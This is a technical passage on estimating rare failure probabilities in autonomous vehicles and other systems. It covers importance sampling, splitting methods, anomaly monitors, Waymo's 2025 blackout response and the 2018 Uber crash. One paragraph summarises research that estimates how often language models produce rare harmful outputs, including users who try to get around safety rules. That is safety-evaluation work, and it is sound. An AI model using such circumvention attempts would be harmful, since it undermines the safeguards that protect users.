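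The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its real probability:

q*(x) = p(x)/P if x fails, and 0 otherwise

Every run then has weight P, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it requires knowing P and which runs fail, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

A proposal can fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the error:

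(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. D measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real mix, and is zero if the two mixes match. In the van example, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the squared error is 1/n.

Search methods can make r large without keeping D small. In the commercial truck study, Warner and colleagues describe both their search methods as importance sampling, but the collision rates they report are values of r, not failure probabilities. Adaptive stress testing had the higher r but would probably have made a poor proposal distribution, because the collisions it found were so similar to one another and so unlikely.

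### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal in several rounds. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre. In each round, the program draws runs from the current proposal and sorts them by how close they came to failure. It keeps the closest tenth, or all the failures if more than a tenth failed. It then chooses the member of the family that best fits the runs it kept, by maximising

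Σ w(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ)

over those runs. The weights w(xᵢ) correct for the fact that the runs came from the current proposal and not from the environment model. When the program keeps only failures, this step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the ideal proposal and the new one.

Suppose a sensor overstates the distance to a van by X standard deviations, X follows a bell curve, and the car crashes if X is above 5. The probability of a crash is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With enough runs in each round, the method goes through these steps:

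| Round | Centre of the proposal | Smallest error among the runs kept | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 (all failures) | 5.19 |

With the final centre, 57% of runs crash. If each round uses 1,000 runs and the tester draws another 1,000 for the estimate, making 5,000 in total, the relative error is about 7.5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 600 million runs for the same error.

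A car's environment has many more variables than a single sensor error. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, point out that the method discards most of its runs and that bell curves become numerically unstable when there are many variables. An improved version keeps all the runs, gives more weight to those closer to failure, and sharpens this distinction each round.

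Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed distribution to the proposal, so that some runs have extreme values from the start, and gradually reduce its share. They also start with more components than they expect to need, typically 20, and let the program delete the extras. On their test problems, their method converged faster than the improved version and gave more accurate estimates.

### Disturbances that add up over a run

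A driving simulator may draw a new disturbance every second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for all its disturbances. Over 60 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 300, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.002. Small mismatches between p and q at each step can therefore give a few runs most of the total weight.

Corso and colleagues let the proposal depend on the current state. As in adaptive stress testing, disturbances become the actions in a Markov decision process, and a neural network learns to choose them. The tester doesn't need to know the simulator's transition probabilities, because they are the same under p and q and cancel out of the weight.

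If the state and the disturbance together determine the next state, the ideal proposal chooses disturbance a in state s with probability

q*(a | s) = p(a | s) × (chance of failure after a) / (chance of failure in s)

For example, suppose the van brakes violently with probability 0.001, and violent braking raises the chance of a crash 500-fold, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The ideal proposal makes the van brake violently with probability 0.001 × 500 = 0.5.

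Corso and colleagues tested the method on a controller that balances a pole, a far simpler system than traffic. The method gave a more accurate estimate than plain Monte Carlo with fewer runs. It also found a range of failures, while adaptive stress testing concentrated on one kind.

Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to driving in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning. They trained the vehicles around the test car to make dangerous manoeuvres more often, and weighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Most states in a drive don't affect safety, so they removed those from the training problem and connected the remaining ones directly. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

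If the program wrongly treats a state as harmless, the other vehicles behave normally in that state, so a crash is still possible but no more frequent than on the road. A test 1,000 times shorter will then usually miss such a crash.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six events that each have a probability of 0.1 given the one before:

P = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

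F₆ is the failure, and each earlier event includes the next. For the roadworks scenario, F₁ could be "the car stops within 40 metres of the first cone" and F₂ "within 25 metres". The tester needn't choose these distances in advance. The program simulates 1,000 runs and sets the first threshold so that the closest 100 fall within it. It then generates 1,000 new runs that all meet that threshold, uses the closest 100 of those to set the next one, and repeats this until a tenth of the runs hit the cones.

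With 1,000 runs in each of the six stages, the relative error would be about 23% if all the runs were independent. Reducing it to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Subset simulation produces the new runs by slightly changing the ones it kept, for instance reducing the viewing distance from 80 metres to 78. It rejects a change if the run no longer meets the threshold, and it rejects some of the others to keep the runs in the proportions given by the environment model. The new runs resemble the old ones, so the real error is larger than the calculation above suggests. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) warns that too few samples at any stage can make the final estimate very inaccurate.

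Importance splitting instead copies runs in progress. When a run crosses a threshold, the program saves the simulator's state and starts several new runs from it, each with fresh random disturbances. This only works if something random can still happen after that point. If the simulator draws the speed, cone positions and viewing distance at the start and these determine the rest, all the copies end the same way.

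Splitting also needs an importance function, which estimates how close each state is to failure. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, call this function the main factor in the method's efficiency. With too few thresholds, most runs end before reaching the next one, while with too many, the program spends much of its time copying runs.

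Dengler and colleagues give the example of a computer system with mains electricity and a backup supply. The system fails only if the backup breaks down before the mains does. Counting broken parts doesn't show how close the system is to failure, because the outcome depends on when the next breakdown and the next repair are due. Earlier methods fixed these times as soon as each countdown started, so a promising run needed several lucky draws at once. The 2026 version of the method can redraw the remaining times, given how much time has already passed, and it stops runs that can no longer fail before the test ends. In the experiments, this made the estimates substantially more accurate.

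A useful importance function may be hard to find for the road crew example. The car stops well short of the cones if the camera software recognises them, and drives through at full speed if it labels them as litter. No runs end in between, so the distance to the cones provides no intermediate stages. The detector's confidence that the cones are litter might work better, but a tester would have to think of this failure before choosing that measure.

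In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written measure with one learned from data. A neural network turns each test case into a list of numbers, and the program measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, where plain Monte Carlo could supply the correct probabilities. The average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the failure rate. But the method needs labelled examples of failures, so it is best suited to failures that testers have already seen.

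### Neural bridge sampling

A hard threshold treats a run that stops just outside 40 metres the same as one that stops at 90. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a gradual penalty, multiplying the probability of each run that hasn't failed by e^(−βd), where d is its distance from failure. When β is zero, the distribution is the environment model, and as β rises, it approaches the ideal proposal. With β at 0.1 per metre, a run that stops 10 metres from failure keeps 37% of its original weight, and with β at 1 per metre, it keeps 0.005%.

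The program moves through a series of such distributions, using the results so far to choose each increase in β. Because the penalty is gradual, the program can calculate which small changes to a run would bring it closer to failure. It then estimates the ratio between the total weights of each pair of consecutive distributions and multiplies these ratios together, much as subset simulation multiplies its conditional probabilities.

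Each ratio is accurate only if the two distributions overlap enough. Sinha and colleagues increased the overlap by training a neural network to transform each distribution into approximately the same bell curve. Adding more intermediate steps would also have increased it, but each step requires more simulations. In their tests, the method did better than the competing methods on a formally verified system under changed conditions, the design of high-precision rockets, and two learned systems for autonomous navigation.

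### When the proposal misses most of the risk

Suppose a car can fail in two ways. Mode A has probability 10⁻⁶ and mode B has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. A tester finds A first and builds a proposal distribution that produces A in half of all runs and B in one run in a million.

With 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that B never appears. In that case, the tester sees about 5,000 failures, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 1%, although the true probability is ten times higher.

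In the other 1% of cases, B appears, usually once, with a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁶ = 9. That single run adds 9/10,000 to the estimate, which is then about 90 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because a 99% chance of about 10⁻⁶ and a 1% chance of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ average out to 10⁻⁵. But a company that runs the test once will most likely get the low figure. It will then calculate a relative error of 1%, because its sample doesn't include B, when the true relative error is about 900%.

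Common checks, such as the effective sample size, don't reveal the problem. The effective sample size falls when a few runs carry most of the weight, but in this example all 5,000 observed failures have equal weights, so it takes its maximum value. Yang and colleagues use this measure to adjust their method, but warn that it can stay high no matter how much of the risk lies in failures that haven't appeared.

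Plain Monte Carlo doesn't have this weakness. Ten million ordinary runs would contain about 100 failures, 90 of them from B. Plain Monte Carlo takes more computation than sampling from a good proposal distribution, but it is safer than sampling from a bad one.

Subset simulation can also miss B. If the runs that lead to B look ordinary until the last moment, the first stages will discard them and keep the runs that lead to A. Helal and Elvira describe a similar fault in an earlier method, whose single proposal distribution could concentrate on one kind of failure. Their method uses many proposal distributions and reassigns samples among them to keep the runs varied. They report more accurate estimates with fewer samples on engineering test problems, including some with several kinds of failure.

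If the tester knows about both failure modes, A and B, it works well to draw half the runs from a proposal for A and half from a proposal for B. The weight of a run is p(x) divided by the average of the two proposals' probabilities for x. If half the runs from each proposal fail, 10,000 runs give an estimate of a 10⁻⁵ failure probability with a relative error of about 1.5%.

Finding B takes exploration. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to test results to predict which inputs fail. They divide their tests equally among inputs where the model is least certain of the result, inputs on the estimated boundary between passing and failing, and inputs in a region where the model predicts failures. They then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling on the model.

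They applied this method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, and reported that developers were using it to support certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tests varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Two variables are few enough to explore thoroughly, but the estimate covers only failures that depend on them. An unusual object on the runway, for example, would have to be added as another variable.

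### Bounds that hold with a limited number of runs

An estimate from importance sampling is right on average, but a regulator may want a limit that holds with, say, 95% confidence after the number of runs that the company actually made. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove such a limit for a defensive proposal. This draws a share α of its runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the environment model, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, where β is now the accepted chance of error,

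P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that haven't appeared in the sample.

In the example with modes A and B, suppose half of the 10,000 runs come from the environment model and the other half all produce A. B still has about a 96% chance of never appearing, in which case the estimate is 10⁻⁶. But the last term of the bound is 0.0017 at 95% confidence, so the bound is above the true value of 10⁻⁵. However, it is about 170 times the true value, which is too high to be of much use.

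For very rare failures, the new bound is weaker than the rule of three, which gives a limit of 3/n after n plain runs without a failure. The last term of the new bound is at least 8.6/n by itself, however good the proposal. The new bound is better with larger samples, in which plain runs would contain many failures and the noise in counting them would dominate. Dietrich and colleagues show this with a car braking behind another. They calculated a supposedly safe set of starting positions and speeds by assuming braking of 8 metres per second squared, then tested it with braking of only 3. The gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling.

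The proof assumes that the runs are independent, that the tester can calculate both probability distributions, and that a reliable check decides which runs fail. The bound applies to the probability of failure in the simulator under the chosen distribution of starting conditions. For the braking car, that distribution was uniform, which is convenient for testing but does not match how often drivers encounter each situation.

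Arief describes another type of upper bound, in which the program draws a region meant to contain every failure and counts everything inside it as a failure. One way to draw the region assumes that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. Arief notes that it can be hard to guarantee that the region contains every failure, that the bound from one version becomes loose when there are many variables, and that the method is not very useful to someone who needs an accurate estimate.

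Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that remains valid if the tester stops early, but it gives only a lower limit on the true probability, and someone deciding whether to release a product would need an upper limit. If the estimates at each stage aren't too high on average, the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ is therefore good evidence that the true probability is above 5 × 10⁻⁸.

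### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, at random from a distribution, so a model that nearly always responds harmlessly to a request may occasionally produce something harmful. Yang and colleagues estimate how often this happens for a fixed request. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. They tested this on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, mostly with harmless target words whose true probabilities they could calculate independently. For words with a chance of between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ of appearing in a 50-token output, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for plain Monte Carlo.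 Including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computing than plain Monte Carlo. For the more common combinations of three words, training used more computing than it saved. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work by Jones and colleagues forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows with the number of queries, and Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs make a particular word the model's top choice.

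These tests are easier than looking for real harm, because the target word specifies what the program should make more likely. For an AI agent that might delete important data, someone has to write a training signal that covers all the ways it could do so. If the signal rewards only delete commands, the altered copy may seldom overwrite a file, and overwriting becomes mode B. Wang and colleagues applied their method to a population of users in which a small share try to get around a model's safety rules. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average when at least one user in 1,000 was hostile, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The result also depends on the assumed share of hostile users, which testers have to estimate separately.

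### Events with probability zero

A tester can compute the exact probability of each output a language model could give to a fixed request, but someone testing a self-driving car has to rely on a model of the environment that was written by hand or fitted to data. Any errors in that environment model cause errors in the importance sampling weights.

Suppose the environment model gives lane closures a probability of zero. A tester who suspects a problem can still put a closure in half of the simulated runs, and the car may hit the cones every time. But each crash has a weight of 0/0.5 = 0, so after 10,000 runs with 5,000 crashes, the estimated failure probability and its estimated error are both zero. The other methods never reach the closure. Subset simulation rejects any change that leads to an impossible run, and neural bridge sampling multiplies the closure's probability of zero by the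 penalty and gets zero. Sinha and colleagues state this limit of their method: "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition".

A probability that is positive but too small can be almost as misleading as zero. If closures occur once in a million trips but the environment model puts them at one in 100 million, their contribution to the estimated failure probability will be 100 times too low. More runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

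In the example, the tester learned that the car hits the cones whenever it meets a closure, which is true however common closures are. If the tester reports this separately, someone with better information, such as a road authority's records, could multiply the crash rate per closure by the real frequency of closures.

Sinha and colleagues also mention calculating the worst failure probability over a range of possible environment models. The range can include closures only if someone has thought of them, as with a range of closure rates in model checking.

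## Recognising an unmodelled situation during operation

No sampling method can usefully estimate the probability of an event that the environment model rules out, so a car will meet some situations for the first time on the road. It can still detect that something is unfamiliar, fall back to a cautious action, send a question to a person, and save a recording that engineers can turn into a test.

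### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection scores each new input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. An object detector's network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. From the training images, engineers calculate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The distance D of a new image is given by

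D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose the list has only two numbers, which follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, D is 8.9, although neither number is further from average than before. With a threshold of 3.7, which would give a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary images, the first image passes and the second raises an alarm.

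Real networks produce hundreds of numbers that don't follow a bell curve, so engineers usually set the threshold by experiment. They might take 100,000 ordinary images not used in training and choose the score that 100 of them exceed. Other scores use the distance to the nearest training example or the disagreement between several separately trained networks. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence, but a classifier divides 100% among the classes it has, so it can label an image of cones "litter" with 98% confidence.

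Engineers can easily measure a detector's false alarm rate because ordinary images are plentiful. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because it requires examples of unmodelled situations, and engineers can only collect ones that somebody has thought of. If a detector catches 99% of the sofas, ladders and deer in a test set, engineers still don't know what share of other unmodelled objects it would catch.

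### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose a fleet meets a million situations, 10 of them unmodelled. Its detector catches 99% of unmodelled situations and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled (10) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary (999,990) | 1,000 | 998,990 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real (9.9 of about 1,010). Detecting all 10 real events would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

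This detector has a recall of 99% and a precision of 1%. Bai and colleagues observe that existing methods for predicting critical events tend either to miss them or to raise too many alarms. If a second model like theirs removed 99% of the false alarms, about 10 would remain alongside the 10 real ones. But their second model is trained on labelled examples of the critical event, and there are none for an unmodelled situation.

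Whether 1% precision is good enough depends on what the car does after an alarm. In the freeway example, an emergency stop carries a penalty of 100, so stopping at all 1,010 alarms adds 101,000. If each of the 9.9 real alarms prevented a fatal crash, the stops would avoid penalties of 99 million, far more than they add. If only one unmodelled situation in a thousand would have ended in a fatal crash, they would avoid 99,000, slightly less than they add. Slowing down at every alarm instead, with a five-second delay each time, would add only about 5,000 in total, so engineers can set a low alarm threshold for slowing down and a higher one for an emergency stop.

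Recording takes even less effort. At two minutes per clip, one person could review all 1,010 saved clips in about 34 hours and find about 10 new situations for the test list.

These figures are counts of situations, not images. A detector that checks ten images a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image, would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this has limited benefit because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to cause the same errors.

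### When nothing looks unusual

A detector that uses only the freeway car's speed, lane and distance must give a coned-off lane the same anomaly score as an empty one. That score is low because empty lanes are among the most common scenes in the training data. A detector that uses a learned code has the same problem if training has led the encoder to give both scenes the same code.

A detector that examines the whole image has a better chance, but a few distant cones change only a small part of it. Some hazards, such as black ice or a stopped truck beyond the crest of a hill, may not appear in the image at all. A carnival float looks very unusual but may need only the normal distance.

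Familiar objects can also be dangerous. An alarm for unfamiliar objects would probably have prevented few of the benchmark collisions that Seyam and colleagues examined, because these involved ordinary vehicles that the planner had nearly always detected.

### Checking the model's own assumptions

A runtime monitor can instead compare the model's predictions with what happens. In the freeway model, if a car holds its speed 50 metres behind a van, the gap a second later will be 45, 50 or 55 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, an event has occurred that has probability zero in the model, and the monitor can raise an alarm at once.

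Probabilities that are wrong but not zero take longer to detect. The model gives the 45-metre outcome a probability of 0.07. If that outcome occurs in 20 of 100 such seconds, the monitor can calculate that a correct model would produce a result this extreme less than once in 50,000 tries, assuming the seconds are independent. Perhaps the road is steeper than the model assumes or the van's driver is unusually erratic, but the gap to a van gives no information about cones.

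Some monitors go further and estimate the probability of staying safe over the next few seconds. A full analysis would take too long during operation, so Cleaveland and colleagues do it in advance on their interval abstraction. For every box and command, a program calculates the lowest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps and stores it in a table. During operation, the monitor only has to look up these probabilities and weight them by its belief about the current state. If the belief assigns probability 0.7 to a gap with a stored value of 0.999 and 0.3 to one with 0.99, the safety estimate is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.9963.

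They call the estimates conservative if, whenever the monitor gives a probability p of staying safe, the system stays safe at least that often. Their monitors met this standard in simulations of water tanks. On the freeway, however, a monitor built from the 4,800-state model would look up the closed lane as if it were open and report that it was safe.

A monitor therefore helps most when it has information that the planner lacks, as Pilone and Bucchioni's satellite safety filter did.

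### What a fallback takes for granted

After an alarm, the car needs an action that is safe even when the cause of the alarm is unknown. Whether stopping is safe depends on the traffic behind.

Suppose the car and a truck behind it are both doing 30 metres per second. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 56 metres. The truck's driver reacts after a second and brakes at 5, so the truck travels 120 metres before stopping. It hits the car unless it started at least 64 metres behind. If the car brakes at 3 instead, a gap of 4 metres is enough, but the car needs 150 metres of clear road ahead. Both ways of stopping therefore depend on an assumption about the space around the car.

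To pull over, a car needs a free shoulder and accurate information about what is around and under it. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a car should reach when it can't continue driving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard defining levels of automation should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4.

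### Asking a person

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars send questions to remote assistance agents, and the software can accept or reject the agents' advice. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once.

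For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by his office, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote agents help their self-driving cars. All seven refused to say, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars rely on that help. Several companies said that a car that can't get an answer in time will typically pull over. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help.

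A prompt answer can also be wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. The software had flagged its uncertainty and requested the right information, so better detection would not have helped. The companies also told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but software that could reliably identify this answer as wrong would have had little need for the agent's help.

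### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request an agent's confirmation that they can proceed, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirmation requests rose sharply and answers came late.

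Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to agents rose well above their usual volume. Cars waited at intersections until an agent replied, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The surge came at around sunset, when an unlit signal is harder to see, though the filing does not give this as a cause.

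Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of the 1,593 stops, and Waymo has not separated out the stops at dark signals, so the total doesn't measure how often the confirmation rule failed.

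*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes some of the consequences. It counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

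The accounts differ in places. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved. The city found at least four such incidents and believes its staff were too busy to record them all. One Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., though it may have stopped for a reason other than a dark traffic signal.

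CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Smith had raised this as a possibility, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention it. In testimony quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager blamed slow replies, which fits the filing. An overloaded queue is therefore the better-supported explanation.

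Waymo's software represented a dark signal and had a sensible rule for it, but the cars apparently lacked a variable for a regional outage. A single dark signal can look the same whether it is the only one in the city or one of hundreds. A short wait for confirmation is harmless only if few other cars are waiting too.

### One event, hundreds of cars

Suppose 30 remote agents serve 800 cars, and each car needs an agent's answer 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 8 cars need one at any moment, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a billion. During a blackout, however, each car might need an answer 30% of the time, so on average 240 cars would need one at once. If a six-hour blackout happens once in three years, the chance of finding the system overloaded at a random moment is about 1 in 4,400, at least 200,000 times the first estimate.

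A weak link between the cars is enough to matter. If n cars each need help with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number that need help is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 800 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance nine times as large as independence would.

The rule of three fails similarly if you count the wrong thing. If 800 cars drive for 1,000 days without a citywide blackout, they log 800,000 car-days but provide only 1,000 days of evidence about the power grid. The upper bound on the blackout rate is therefore 3 in 1,000 days, and doubling the fleet doesn't lower it. A larger fleet would make a blackout's consequences worse, so the city wants emergency requirements to grow with fleet size. A low crash rate per mile doesn't rule out these consequences, because it doesn't count cars that block ambulances without crashing.

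The delays can also cause further delays. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculates that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. This alert checks the assumption that requests arrive at their usual rate. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the missing variable and reduces requests. In March, it told the city's supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

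These changes should help in another blackout, but they are less useful if the next emergency also blocks roads or cuts communications. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations.

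Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that in November the company decided to pause rides in the Bay Area before a forecast storm.

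Withdrawing the whole fleet is also a fallback, and it works best with advance notice and clear roads. Waymo had no warning of the substation fire, and most reports of trouble that evening came between 6 and 8 p.m., after it had suspended service, because its cars still had to get through the jammed streets.

The city has asked for the number, length and location of the stops so that it can test emergency plans in exercises. Engineers could use the same records to build a simulation, with fleet size and the number of agents as parameters. They would have to simulate all the cars together, because 829 separate replays, each with an agent free to answer immediately, would not produce a queue.

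## Two crashes examined: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The San Francisco blackout caused harm mainly through delays. In two earlier cases, automated cars hit pedestrians, and investigators got logs detailed enough to distinguish gaps in the software's model from other errors.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Software was driving the vehicle, a converted Volvo XC90, with a safety operator at the wheel. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

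The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted where objects would go. The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicyclist, pedestrian or "other". The class usually came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a travel lane. The software predicted a path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still project a path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

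Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Herzberg's class changed many times:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
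| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency.

The car's software then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the car couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

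The braking limits probably mattered more than the delay. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Braking at once within those limits would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian, if the brakes had responded instantly.

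### What the model left out, and what else went wrong

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software had a variable for a pedestrian's goal, but crossing the road was not a possible value when the pedestrian was away from a crosswalk. This omission is closest to a cut state, though the NTSB doesn't say whether anyone had judged such crossings unlikely or had not thought of them.

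When Uber's system discarded the tracking history, it merged the state of an object that had been moving sideways for three seconds with that of one that had just appeared. It represented both as a stationary object of unknown speed. The sensors had been following Herzberg all along, so the information needed to tell the two apart was available.

The wrong labels were a misjudgement, since "pedestrian" was one of the software's options. It is less clear why the software never used it. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but it also describes pedestrians away from crosswalks as something the software could identify. Either way, the wrong labels did so much damage because of the way the software predicted her path. It could have projected that path from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. Even with the wrong label, keeping her history would have given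 it evidence that the "vehicle" was moving sideways.

Several other layers could still have prevented the crash:

- **The operator.** She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the place where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.
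- **The factory brakes.** Uber's software switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.
- **The company.** Uber's unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and supervisors seldom checked the recordings of operators at work.

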